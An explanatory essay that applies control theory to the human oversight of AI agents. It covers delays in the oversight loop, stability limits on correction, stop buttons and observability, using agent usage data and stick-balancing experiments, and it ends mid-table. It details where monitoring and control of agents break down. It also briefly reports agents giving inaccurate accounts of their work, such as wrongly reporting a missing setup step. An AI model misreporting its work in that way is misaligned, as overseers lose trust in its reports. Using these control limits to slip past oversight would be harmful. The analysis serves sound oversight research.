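# Delay and observability as limits on overseeing fast autonomous agents

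## The oversight loop and where its delays arise

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so its output can run a program, change a file or send a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, uses a similar definition. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the cycle in which an agent works. The model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result, and uses that result to choose the following step. The paper also distinguishes the model from its harness, the surrounding software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions, and from its environment, the files, accounts or machines on which it acts. A person who wants to stop or redirect an agent mid-task usually does so through the harness.

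Supervision adds a second, slower cycle around this one, called the oversight loop. The agent acts, a person or a monitoring program observes, judges and intervenes, and the agent's course changes. Each stage takes time, and the observation nearly always leaves something out. Control theory, the study of how to steer a process by measuring it, has many results about such loops. A basic one is that delay can make an otherwise effective correction harmful.

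### A shower with a long pipe

The usual everyday example is a shower. As the mathematics magazine Plus describes it, the bather turns up the heat and nothing happens, because the hot water still has to travel through the pipes, so the bather turns it up further. When the hot water arrives, it is far too hot. The bather turns it down, and once that change comes through, the water is too cold.

This bathroom example illustrates most of the vocabulary of feedback. The *state* of a system is everything about its present condition that affects what it will do next. The temperature the bather feels on the skin is a *measurement*. Turning the tap in response to the measurement is *feedback*, and the *gain*, written *k*, is how far the bather turns it for each degree of error. The loop is *stable* if a disturbance dies away and *unstable* if it grows.

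Suppose the shower water starts 10 degrees too cold and takes four seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. Once a second, the bather corrects the temperature at the tap by half the error felt at that moment. Without the delay, the error would halve every second. With it, the bather keeps adding heat for four seconds before feeling any change. After ten seconds the water is 17.5 degrees too hot, after nineteen it is almost 29 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. If the bather instead corrects by only a tenth of the felt error each second, the water is within half a degree of comfortable after seventeen seconds, even with the same delay.

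*Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* uses the same example to explain why strong correction fails. The temperature at the shower head is only part of the state. To predict how that temperature will change, the bather would need to know the temperature at every point along the pipe.

An agent may have taken actions that have not yet reached the log, started jobs that are still running, or been sent instructions it has not yet read. The latest log entry may therefore be out of date, and it may also be incomplete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools and their inputs, its plans, and its exchanges with other components, any of which can change or disappear during the run. It is a position paper, but it draws on decades of automation research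 to argue that checking only the finished output misses many errors.

Delay can come from a source that is hard to see, such as a sluggish actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. In a worked example in *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), a controller keeps a simple simulated process on target. When the actuator is made sluggish and the controller is left unchanged, the loop becomes unstable, and the controller ends up amplifying the deviations it should remove.

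### Where the time goes

Engineers break the delay in a control loop into parts. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a heated water tank that must stay between 20 and 90 degrees. The delays include the time taken to read the thermometer, send the signal and execute the command, and together they can let the temperature go outside that range.

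An agent under human supervision has two more, because a person has to get round to looking and then has to think. The total delay, written τ, runs from a change in the agent's situation to the moment a correction of it takes effect:

τ = τ(logging) + τ(transmission) + τ(waiting) + τ(judgement) + τ(effect)

- Logging is the time until a record of the action exists. If the harness writes its log only at the end of a run, this can be as long as the run itself.
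- Transmission is the time the record takes to reach the overseer. On an ordinary network it is usually tiny.
- Waiting lasts until someone looks, and it lengthens when reviewers have a queue.
- Judgement covers reading the record, understanding it and deciding what to do.
- Effect is the time from that decision until the agent's course actually changes.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,581 pull requests made by GitHub's Copilot agent. A pull request is a proposed change to code that a developer can accept or reject. In one that the study describes in detail, the agent ran three times, once for about 17 minutes and twice for a little under 10. The pull request was open for 6 hours and 17 minutes, but the agent worked for only about 36 minutes and was idle for roughly nine tenths of the time. The timestamps don't show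 how much of the idle time the developer spent reading the code and how much they spent on something else.

The last part of the delay falls between the reviewer's judgment and the completed correction. Copilot responds only to comments that tag it by name. In another of these pull requests, a colleague's review comments lacked the tag and never reached the agent. When a developer asked it to address them, it replied that it could see nothing further to do. Even when a correction gets through, the agent needs time to carry it out. The run after a developer's first intervention averaged about 20 steps, compared with 41 for the run before it.

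### Overshoot, runaway and the irreversible act

The complaint that oversight is "too slow" can refer to three different failures, and they call for different cures.

Delayed feedback can lead an overseer to overcorrect. For example, a manager might read on Monday that a customer-service agent grants too many refunds, and tighten its instructions. Tuesday's report still covers decisions from before the change, so the manager tightens the instructions again. By Thursday the agent refuses nearly everyone. The original error would not have grown on its own, but the repeated corrections pushed the agent too far the other way. The manager can avoid this by making smaller corrections, or by waiting to see the effect of one change before making another.

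In a runaway, the error grows by itself. For example, an agent writes a faulty function, its later steps build on the function, and other agents copy the result. If the error grows exponentially at a rate *p*, then after a time *t* it is e^(*pt*) times its original size, and it doubles every ln 2 / *p*. If it doubles every ten minutes and the total delay is thirty minutes, then by the time the correction takes effect, the error is eight times as large as the one the overseer judged. A gentle correction may avoid overshoot, but the error keeps growing because the correction removes less than the error adds. A more forceful correction risks overshoot. For some combinations of growth rate and delay, no strength of correction works.

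An irreversible action can cause lasting harm even if the error neither grows nor oscillates, as when an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address. A correction of any strength helps only if it takes effect before the point of no return, the first action after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. Irreversible actions seem to be rare at present. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, and 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it could not detect a series of individually reversible steps that together have an irreversible effect.

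### Watching an agent and being able to change it

Whether an overseer can catch any of these failures depends on when the oversight happens. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish three kinds. In real-time ("synchronous") oversight, a person watches the system run and can intervene in the decision at hand. In after-the-fact ("asynchronous") oversight, a person reads logs daily or weekly and changes how the system behaves in future. In advance ("anticipatory") oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them after seeing how it behaves. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it, although a person can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

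Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time if the reviewer can still stop each decision before it has any effect, however long the review takes. They therefore classify holding back a batch of decisions until someone has reviewed them as real-time oversight with latency. When an act is irreversible, after-the-fact review can only make the next one less likely. Limits set in advance apply to each decision without delay, but revising them is itself an oversight loop, and often a slow one.

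They also distinguish between required approvals and vetoes, which matters a great deal for delay. A required approval is a "gate", where the agent waits until the person agrees, so a slow review holds up the work and costs money. A veto is a "switch", where the agent carries on unless the person steps in, so a slow review leaves its actions uncorrected for longer.

As they gain experience, users appear to shift from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic, newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's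 starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. That seems plausible, but it also means that these users depend more on noticing trouble in time.

Being able to see a problem is also separate from being able to act on it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that operate before or during a system's work and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that mostly come afterwards or at the level of policy, and that serve to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid more. They note that oversight can prevent a failure only when it is backed by some form of control. Their terms differ from those of Baum and Laux, who class a limit set in advance as a mode of corrective involvement, where Manheim and Homewood call it control. But both papers agree that when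 a system runs too fast for people, as a fuel injector does, people have to set its limits beforehand.

*Humanwashing* (2026) explains the difference using two meanings of "loop". A colleague who is "in the loop" receives information, while a control loop returns to where it started, so what a person learns comes back to the machine as a change.

Overseers may be unsure whether their interventions matter when the return path is missing. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students, and so applied it to the assistant only once. The researchers made six changes to the tutors'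 interface. Some eased the boredom and isolation of the work, but the tutors still doubted whether their interventions mattered. The sample was small and came from one course, but the result is hardly surprising, because a new interface cannot supply a missing connection between the feedback and the assistant. Zhu and Cai warn against the related mistake of treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

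### Seconds for the agent, hours for the reviewer

Most stretches of unattended work are short. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions. The 99.9th percentile in Anthropic's data rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly; in *SWE-chat* it is 55 minutes. Agents that receive a whole task at the outset typically run for a length of time between the median and these extremes. Sohail and colleagues report that Copilot's first run on a pull request had a median length of 14.9 minutes and 35 steps, and that 58% of the pull requests drew no human intervention. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the median session with the models of late 2026 took between 3 and 12 minutes,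 except for one model, whose median was 29 minutes.

The Copilot medians work out to roughly 25 seconds a step, but people intervene far less often. In the logs of one software project, *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) counts 10,328 tool actions and 374 human messages, or about 28 actions per message. Nearly one in five messages corrected a mistake by the agent, so the developer was paying attention, but the agent could still build two dozen more actions on an early mistake before the developer next wrote anything.

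Formal review is even slower. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between 2 and 3 hours by early 2026. This figure overstates the human delay because it includes time the agent spends revising its work. At Copilot's pace, an agent that kept working would take about 300 to 400 more steps in those 2 to 3 hours. Automated review is much faster. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait of between one and five minutes for a first AI review, or about 3 to 11 steps.

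Delay matters less when an agent submits a pull request, because the new code normally does nothing until someone merges it. An agent with direct access to a live database or a payment system may have no such approval step, and then it keeps acting throughout the delay.

One person may also have to watch several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, in June 2026. During the week they examined, about two thirds of users outside the company never ran two agents at once, while almost 29% of OpenAI employees ran five or more at once at some point. The median employee's agents worked a total of 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

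## How much delay a correcting loop can bear

The bather in the shower corrected too strongly, given the four-second delay, and did better with smaller corrections. There is an exact threshold above which corrections are too strong, and it depends only on the gain and the delay.

Write x(t) for the size of the error at time t, and suppose to begin with that the error stays the same when nobody corrects it. The overseer sees it with a total delay τ and removes it at a rate proportional to what they see:

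x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Here x′(t) is the error's current rate of change, and x(t − τ) is the error one delay ago. With a gain k of 0.1 per minute, an overseer whose report lists 50 faulty records removes 5 a minute. Engineers call this proportional correction. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) shows that the error dies away if and only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

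At the limit, the error moves back and forth in swings of constant size. Its rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the error, so a correction that opposes the error will keep the swings going if it arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late. A full cycle therefore lasts four times the delay. If a manager's corrections take a day to show up in the reports, each cycle at this limit should last about four days.

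The bather who corrected by half the felt error each second had a kτ of 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is over the limit, and that correction alone caused the oscillation. The bather who corrected by a tenth had a kτ of 0.4, which is under it. Correcting once a second instead of continuously lowers the limit slightly, but not enough to change either result.

### When the error also grows

For an error that multiplies, the equation needs one more term:

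x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The error grows at a rate that depends on its current size, but the correction depends on its size one delay earlier. The gain has to be larger than the growth rate p to shrink the error, but small enough to avoid overshoot. As the delay lengthens, the upper limit on the gain falls until it meets the lower limit.

To find where, look again for a wave of constant height, x(t) = sin ωt, where ω sets how fast it swings. Putting this into the equation and matching the two sides gives two conditions:

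p = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ

Dividing the second by the first gives tan ωτ = ω/p, or

pτ = ωτ / tan ωτ

The tangent of an angle between zero and a quarter turn is larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is below 1. Proportional correction can therefore succeed only if pτ < 1, so the total delay must be shorter than 1/p.

The same limit follows without trigonometry. If k equals p, the weakest correction that could hold the error steady, the equation becomes x′(t) = p [x(t) − x(t − τ)], so the error's speed is p times the amount it grew during the last delay. If it has been growing at a steady speed v, that amount is vτ, and the new speed is pτ times v. When pτ is below 1, the growth slows and stops, and a slightly larger k then brings the error back to zero. When pτ is above 1, the growth accelerates.

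Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, proves the exact result for any given gain. In the notation used here, the critical delay is

τ_c = arccos(p/k) / √(k² − p²)

With no growth this reduces to π/(2k), the limit for the simpler equation. As k falls towards p, the critical delay rises towards 1/p without reaching it. The theorem also covers errors that fade on their own. If they fade at least as fast as the overseer corrects them, the loop is stable however late the corrections arrive.

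### Faults that double every twenty minutes

Suppose several coding agents copy and build on one another's faulty functions, and the amount of faulty work doubles every 20 minutes. This assumed doubling time gives a growth rate of p = ln 2 / 20, or about 0.035 per minute, and a critical delay of 1/p, or about 29 minutes. In that time, an uncorrected error grows to about 2.7 times its original size.

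Let x be positive when the code contains faulty work and negative when the overseer has gone too far, for example by deleting sound code that other agents depend on. In the equation both kinds of damage multiply at the same rate. Nishiguchi's formula then gives the gains that work at each delay:

| Total delay τ (minutes) | pτ | Workable gain k (per minute) | Shortest possible halving time of the error (minutes) |
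|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.035 to 0.292 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.035 to 0.136 | 11 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.035 to 0.084 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.035 to 0.058 | 45 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.035 to 0.043 | 130 |
| 30 | 1.04 | none | none |

With a delay of 15 minutes, an overseer who aims for the middle of the workable range can misjudge the strength of the correction by about 40% and still succeed. With a delay of 25 minutes, the margin is about 10%. The growth rate matters just as much. If the faults actually double every 17 minutes, no correction strength works at a delay of 25 minutes.

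The last column comes from the same limit. Making an error shrink at a rate r is mathematically equivalent to holding steady an error that grows at p + r, so (p + r)τ must be below 1 and the fastest possible recovery rate is r = 1/τ − p. The loop stops being much use long before the delay reaches its critical value. At 25 minutes it is still stable, but even with the best gain the error takes over two hours to halve.

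An overseer whose delay has grown has to correct more gently, and adding effort doesn't help. A gain of 0.1 works well with a delay of 10 minutes, but makes the swings grow with a delay of 15. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* reports the same effect in a model of how people stand upright, where the corrections have to weaken when the delay in the nervous system increases.

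These delays are short by the standards of human review. While a pull request waits two hours for a merge, the faults in this example would double six times, to 64 times their original number. Automated review would be fast enough if the agents acted on its comments immediately.

The 29-minute ceiling applies to proportional correction, not to every controller. An overseer who can work out the present state from the old report can tolerate a longer delay, although a different limit then applies.

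### Balancing a stick

The best experimental evidence on such limits comes from people balancing things. An upright stick is unstable, so any tilt grows by itself, and the person holding it reacts a fraction of a second late. Without correction, a small tilt φ follows φ″ = aφ, where φ″ is the tilt's acceleration and a is larger for shorter sticks. The tilt then grows exponentially at a rate of √a.

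A balancer who reacts only to the tilt will fail at any delay, because a stick has momentum and swings past the upright. Stepan (2009), in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*, shows that the balancer also has to respond to how fast the tilt is changing. For a balancer who responds to both, the critical delay is √(2/a). We can find this value without knowing the stick's mass or length by hanging the stick from its end, timing one full swing, and dividing that time by π√2, or about 4.4.

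*Semi-discretization and the time-delayed PDA feedback control of human balance* (Insperger, Milton and Stepan, 2015) adds a response to a third signal, the tilt's acceleration. This raises the critical delay to as much as 2/√a, about 41% longer than without it. The balancer can approach this limit but not reach it, because too strong a response to acceleration destabilises the loop at any delay. These figures are for balancing sticks and don't transfer to the coding agents. But an overseer who also knows how fast the faults are spreading can probably tolerate more delay than one who only has a count.

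For a uniform stick whose lower end the balancer moves at will, a is 3g/(2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the stick. Solving for L gives the shortest stick that anyone could balance with tilt and speed alone:

L = (3/4) g τ²

Doubling the delay makes the shortest stick four times as long. A one-metre stick allows a delay of about 0.37 seconds.

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the prediction by adding delay. Their 27 participants, novices aged 19 to 42, used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. Every stick looked 23 centimetres long but fell like a stick of whatever length the researchers chose. After ten minutes of practice with a five-metre stick, each participant worked down to shorter ones. A length counted as balanced if the participant kept the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20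 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The researchers then repeated the search for the shortest stick each participant could balance, raising the added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds up to 300.

The added delay came on top of the participants' own reaction time and the lag in the equipment. To measure reaction time, the researchers made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first correction after it reappeared, which took 270 milliseconds on average. The screen, mouse and software added another 122 milliseconds. The total delay therefore ranged from roughly 390 to 690 milliseconds. The formula predicts that the shortest stick should become about three times as long over that range.

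The shortest stick participants could balance did grow with the square of the delay. For 21 of the 27 participants, a curve of that form accounted for more than 85% of the variation in their results. But every participant needed a longer stick than the formula's minimum. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the gap to people misjudging the tilt and its speed and not moving their hands exactly as intended. In their model, allowing for a 10% error in the response to tilt more than doubles the shortest stick. From the size of the gap, they estimate that participants' errors averaged at most 14% if the errors affected only the response to tilt, or at most 40% if they affected only the response to its speed.

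Everyone in the experiment faced the delays in the same increasing order, so practice may have helped with the longer ones. Still, the test was direct because the researchers changed little besides the delay. It also suggests that a real overseer will fail well before the theoretical limit.

A simpler stick-balancing task is closer to the coding example. In *To react or not to react?*, Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014) had ten people balance a simulated stick without momentum, which falls as if through thick syrup. Near the upright, its tilt follows x′ = px, like the faults in the code. Nobody dropped the slow version, for which 1/p was 0.7 seconds. Nine of the ten dropped the fast version, for which 1/p was 0.3 seconds, in the worst case more than six times a minute. If these people reacted about as quickly as those in the later experiment, their delay was a little under 0.3 seconds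 before any lag in the equipment. The comparison is rough because the people and equipment differed between the experiments, but the falls appear near the limit set by pτ < 1.

### Stop buttons and other switches

Many controls on agents are either on or off, such as a block on a tool or a strict review mode. Engineers call this kind of controller a relay. It pushes at full strength in one direction or the other, depending only on whether the last reading was above or below the target.

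A process controlled by a relay with a delay never settles. *Steady Modes in Relay Systems with Delay*, by Fridman, Fridman and Shustin, begins with a process that doesn't grow on its own. The relay pushes the error down through zero and keeps pushing for one more delay because its reading is old, then reverses and does the same on the other side. The error zigzags in a pattern that repeats every four delays.

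When the error grows, it may also escape. A relay that removes M faults a minute can turn the error around only while the growth, px, is smaller than M, so it can't bring back an error of M/p or more. Each time the error crosses zero, the relay pushes the wrong way for one delay, which takes the error out to (M/p)(e^(pτ) − 1). This stays below M/p only if e^(pτ) is less than 2, so the delay has to be shorter than one doubling time. For the coding agents, that limit is 20 minutes, compared with 29 for proportional correction. Even at shorter delays the swings are large: a relay that removes 10 faulty functions a minute lets the error swing by about 120 functions either way at a 10-minute delay, and by nearly 200 at 15.

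Designers often add a margin so that a relay doesn't flip at every small change. Co's *Relay-Stabilization and Identification of Unstable Processes* shows that this margin shortens the permitted delay. With a margin of one fifth of the escape point, the limit for the coding agents would fall from 20 minutes to just under 15. Co checked the formula on a simulated process with a predicted limit of 0.1277 time units. The process kept cycling within bounds at a delay of 0.1276 and diverged at 0.1278.

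A full stop, unlike a proportional correction, ends the growth in faults. If the overseer presses the stop button on seeing 10 faulty functions in a 30-minute-old report, there are about 28 by the time the agents halt, but no new ones appear after that. A stop button can therefore contain a process that no proportional correction could stabilise. A longer delay still lets more damage build up before the halt. It also wastes more working time, because after the clean-up the agents sit idle until a clean report arrives.

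This depends on the button stopping everything that spreads the error, including other agents that have already copied it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, particularly when the agents' actions are irreversible.

### What the growth rate and gain would be for AI agents

The growth rate p would be the speed at which one agent error leads to more. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) come closest to estimating something like it in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*. They describe a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one, and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. They ask whether knowing about earlier errors helps predict later ones.

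The researchers compared two statistical models on two datasets. One model used only the context, such as the repository and how long the session had run. The other also used the history of errors, with each past error temporarily raising the expected rate of new ones. The first dataset had 163 coding sessions. They held back 78 of these, containing 52 errors, for the test. The second dataset had 950 runs on tasks where goals and constraints conflict. Including the error history improved the predictions on both datasets.

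So agent errors come in clusters, but that doesn't mean p is positive. In a model of this type, errors multiply only if each one triggers more than one further error on average. If each triggers half an error on average, the clusters die out by themselves. Some of the clustering may also occur because some sessions are harder than others in ways the context variables miss. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and their error labels provisional. The earlier work they review has mixed results. In a test of six multi-agent frameworks, a single planted error could spread into widespread failure, but in another set of multi-agent systems, false statements faded as they passed along the chain.

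It seems safest to treat p as specific to each arrangement of agents, positive in some and negative in others. Shared memory and automatic reuse of code would probably raise p. Tests that reject faulty work before another agent can use it would lower p, and halving p doubles the delay the loop can bear.

The gain k would be the fraction of the reported error that the overseer removes in a minute. For a team repairing code, it depends on the team's size and how quickly its members work. For a manager tightening an agent's instructions, it is how much the agent's behaviour changes for each unit of reported error, which the manager may not know in advance. A repair team also has a maximum speed. If it can fix two faulty functions a minute while their number doubles every 20 minutes, it falls permanently behind once there are more than about 58 of them, whatever its delay.

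Yan and colleagues then model when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand back control. They assume that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. They acknowledge that detection delay would let incidents accumulate before a takeover, but leave that delay for a different model.

### The objection that oversight is not a linear loop

The equations describe an overseer who corrects continuously and in exact proportion to the error. Hardly anyone supervises an agent this way. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who use software agents set up controls before writing a prompt and revise the plan with the agent before it begins. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that several recent classifications of oversight, including Baum and Laux's, have converged on the anticipatory kind, in which nobody intervenes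 while the agent acts.

People balancing sticks don't behave as the equations predict. In the experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, nine of the ten participants kept the mouse completely still for 22% to 42% of the time with the fast stick. The more skilled participants often didn't correct small but visible tilts. *The time-delayed inverted pendulum* (Milton, Cabrera and colleagues, 2009) compared a motor-driven pendulum, a stick on a fingertip and a person standing quietly. All three wandered within bounds instead of coming to rest upright. For the stick on the fingertip, the person's delay was at least as long as the critical delay in the simple model, yet people can balance such sticks.

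Some of these departures matter less than they appear to. *The effects of sensory quantization and control torque saturation on human balance* (Gyebrószki, Csernák and colleagues, 2021) simulates a standing person who can't feel small tilts and whose ankles can push only so hard. Both limitations widened the range of gains that kept the person upright, because they prevent overcorrection, but neither raised the critical delay. The paper notes a similar result for coarse sensing in the equation that describes the coding agents here. An overseer who ignores small problems may therefore find it easier to choose a workable gain, but gets no extra time to respond.

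Correcting at intervals rather than continuously makes little difference either, provided that the information is equally old. Insperger and colleagues compared the two, and at the same average delay the critical values differed by about 1%. The one exception they found is that a controller that acts at once on a fresh measurement can, in theory, stabilise the stick however rarely it acts. A reviewer who sees the current state once an hour is better placed than one who constantly watches an hour-old feed, although the error still grows between checks.

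In the equations, planning and advance restrictions appear as a lower growth rate or a smaller starting error. They make errors easier to correct, but the loop must still correct any they don't prevent.

The objection is stronger against the equation's assumption that overcorrection does damage that multiplies, which may be false for faulty code. The number of faults can't fall below zero, and removing every copy ends the spread. With a 30-minute delay, where the table has no workable gain, a gain of 0.1 per minute would then clear all the faults in about 28 minutes, and the overshoot that ruins the linear loop would never begin. But the overseer would have to find faults that the delayed report doesn't list yet. When faults double every 20 minutes, about 65% of those present are less than 30 minutes old, so removing only the listed ones would leave the majority to keep spreading.

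Therefore, only the comparison between the delay and the doubling time carries over to real agents. The 29 minutes are not a safety threshold for them. If the delay is a small fraction of the doubling time, almost any sensible correction will work. If the delay is longer than the doubling time, adjusting the strength of the correction is unlikely to be enough, and the overseer has to stop the agents, slow the spread or get better information.

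### Measurements on AI agents

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of oscillation in people's oversight of AI agents, but there is theory. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives stability conditions, including bounds on delay, for control systems with an AI agent inside the loop. The closest experiment is *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), in which language models repeatedly estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. In each round, a program that knew the right answer took a model's error from some rounds earlier, multiplied it by a gain, and subtracted the result from the current estimate. It then gave the model the new figure as a suggestion, alongside the other models' estimates.

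If the models followed the suggestions exactly, the loop would be stable at any gain up to 2 with no lag, but only up to about 0.285 with a lag of five rounds. For the shower, which has a lag of four one-second steps, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.35, between the bather's gains of 0.5 and 0.1.

The real models passed on the delayed corrections, with deviations that varied by model. But the paper states that its measures don't establish a lasting oscillation, and an audit found that the delays in the stored data were one round shorter than labeled. The corrector was also a program with access to the right answers, whereas a human overseer needs time to judge whether there is an error at all.

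## What can be reconstructed from late and partial observations

The 29-minute ceiling for the coding agents applies to an overseer whose corrections are proportional to what an old report shows. A better overseer would use the report to estimate the current state and base corrections on that estimate. But the report may not contain enough information to determine the state, and any error in the report grows as the overseer projects it forward to the present.

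### Kalman's test

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when an observer can work out a system's whole internal state from only its outputs and the commands sent to it. Engineers call a system observable when this is possible.

Suppose the coding agents share a memory, a file of notes that they all read and write, and some of the notes are false. Agents copy false notes into new ones, so the number of false notes, m, doubles every 20 minutes. In the same 20 minutes each false note leads an agent to write one faulty function, while automated tests remove half of the faulty functions, c, already in the code. Counting in steps of 20 minutes:

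m(next) = 2m

c(next) = ½c + m

An overseer who counts only the faulty functions can also work out the number of false notes. If one report lists 40 faulty functions and the next lists 50, the tests have removed 20 of the original 40, so 30 of the 50 are new. There must have been 30 false notes at the first report, and there are 60 now. If the overseer deleted any functions between the reports, the calculation must account for them, so it requires the overseer's commands as well as the measurements.

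An overseer who counts only the false notes sees 30, then 60, then 120. These counts would be the same whether the code held no faulty functions or a thousand, because nothing in the code affects the notes. The overseer therefore cannot determine c from these counts, however long they watch.

Kalman's test is a general method that gives the same answers by comparing how the readings depend on the starting values of m and c. For the overseer who counts functions, the first reading is 0m + 1c and the second is 1m + ½c. Neither pair of coefficients, (0, 1) or (1, ½), is a multiple of the other, so the two readings determine both unknowns. Counting notes gives (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the second reading adds no information. In general, a linear system with n variables is observable if and only if its first n readings give n independent rows of coefficients. If the matrix A describes one step of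 the process and C describes the sensor, these rows are C, CA, …, CA^(n−1). Later readings are combinations of the first n, so an overseer who fails the test can't recover all the starting values by waiting for more readings.

### Hidden errors that fade and hidden errors that grow

In this example, the overseer who counts only notes can still estimate the number of faulty functions fairly well by starting with a guess and updating it with the second equation. If they guess zero when the truth is 400, the tests halve the error every 20 minutes, so after two hours it is about 6. Engineers call a system detectable if any error in estimating its hidden parts shrinks away like this.

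Without the tests, and if the agents copy faulty functions too, the number of faulty functions also doubles every 20 minutes. Suppose two situations produce the same notes, but one starts with one more faulty function than the other. The overseer orders the same corrections in both, which can't close the gap between them. The gap doubles every 20 minutes and reaches 64 functions after two hours. However many functions the overseer removes or adds, the error grows without bound in at least one of the two situations.

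Counting the functions would help, because their number again depends on both variables. Faster reports on the notes or a more skilful overseer wouldn't help.

### The price of acting on an old reading

Even an observable system gives the overseer trouble if the readings are late and slightly wrong. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculate how much trouble is unavoidable. A person balances a stick on one hand, sees a point on the stick with some error, and responds after a delay τ. If the error in what they see swings back and forth at a steady rhythm, the stick ends up swinging at the same rhythm. The size of its swing, divided by the size of the error, is the amplification. It varies with the rhythm, and at the worst rhythm it is at least

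e^(pτ)

where p is the rate at which an uncorrected tilt grows. This holds when the person watches the tip.

Someone balancing a stick who sees it tilt can't tell at first whether the tilt is real. A real tilt grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the hand responds, where p is the tilt's growth rate and τ is the delay, so the response has to be large enough to cancel the larger tilt. If the tilt was a misreading, a response of that size disturbs an upright stick.

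The proof considers a measurement error that grows at the rate p. Any controller that keeps the stick up must amplify such an error by a factor of exactly 1. The delay multiplies the response by e^(−pτ), so the rest of the loop must multiply it by e^(pτ) for the product to be 1. By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, the rest of the loop must then amplify at least one steady oscillation by at least that much. The delay shifts the timing of a steady oscillation without changing its size, so the whole loop amplifies that oscillation by the same factor as the rest of the loop does.

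The bound applies to every linear controller, including one that predicts the present from the past. Prediction can get the overseer past the 29-minute ceiling, but the controller will still amplify fluctuations in the count by at least e^(pτ) at the worst frequency. For the coding agents, this factor is 2 raised to the number of doubling times in the delay, or about 2.8 at 30 minutes, 8 at an hour and 64 at two hours. At a two-hour delay, a count that fluctuates by 5 functions at that frequency will make the amount of faulty work swing by at least 320.

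Tuning a controller to respond less to errors at some frequencies makes it respond more at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Leong and Doyle show that a weighted average of the logarithm of the amplification, taken over all frequencies, is at least pτ. An overseer who learns to disregard the hourly noise in a report may therefore become more sensitive to slower errors in it.

### Watching the wrong point

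Someone who watches a low point on the stick pays more. The hand's movement and the tilt can cancel at that point, so that it looks still while the stick is moving. If the stick has length l and the balancer watches a point at height l₀, then Leong and Doyle define

q = √(g / (l − l₀))

and the bound becomes

e^(pτ) × |(p + q) / (p − q)|

A large q means a good viewpoint. When the gaze is at the tip, q is infinite and the second factor is 1. As the gaze drops, q falls towards p and the factor grows.

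The formulas treat the stick as if its weight were all at the top, so a one-metre stick here behaves like an ordinary uniform stick of 1.5 metres. If it is light compared with the arm, p is about 3.1 per second, and a tilt doubles in 0.22 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle take as typical for a person, the bound is as follows:

| Height of the point watched (metres) | Factor due to the viewpoint | Smallest possible worst amplification |
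|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tip) | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 36 |

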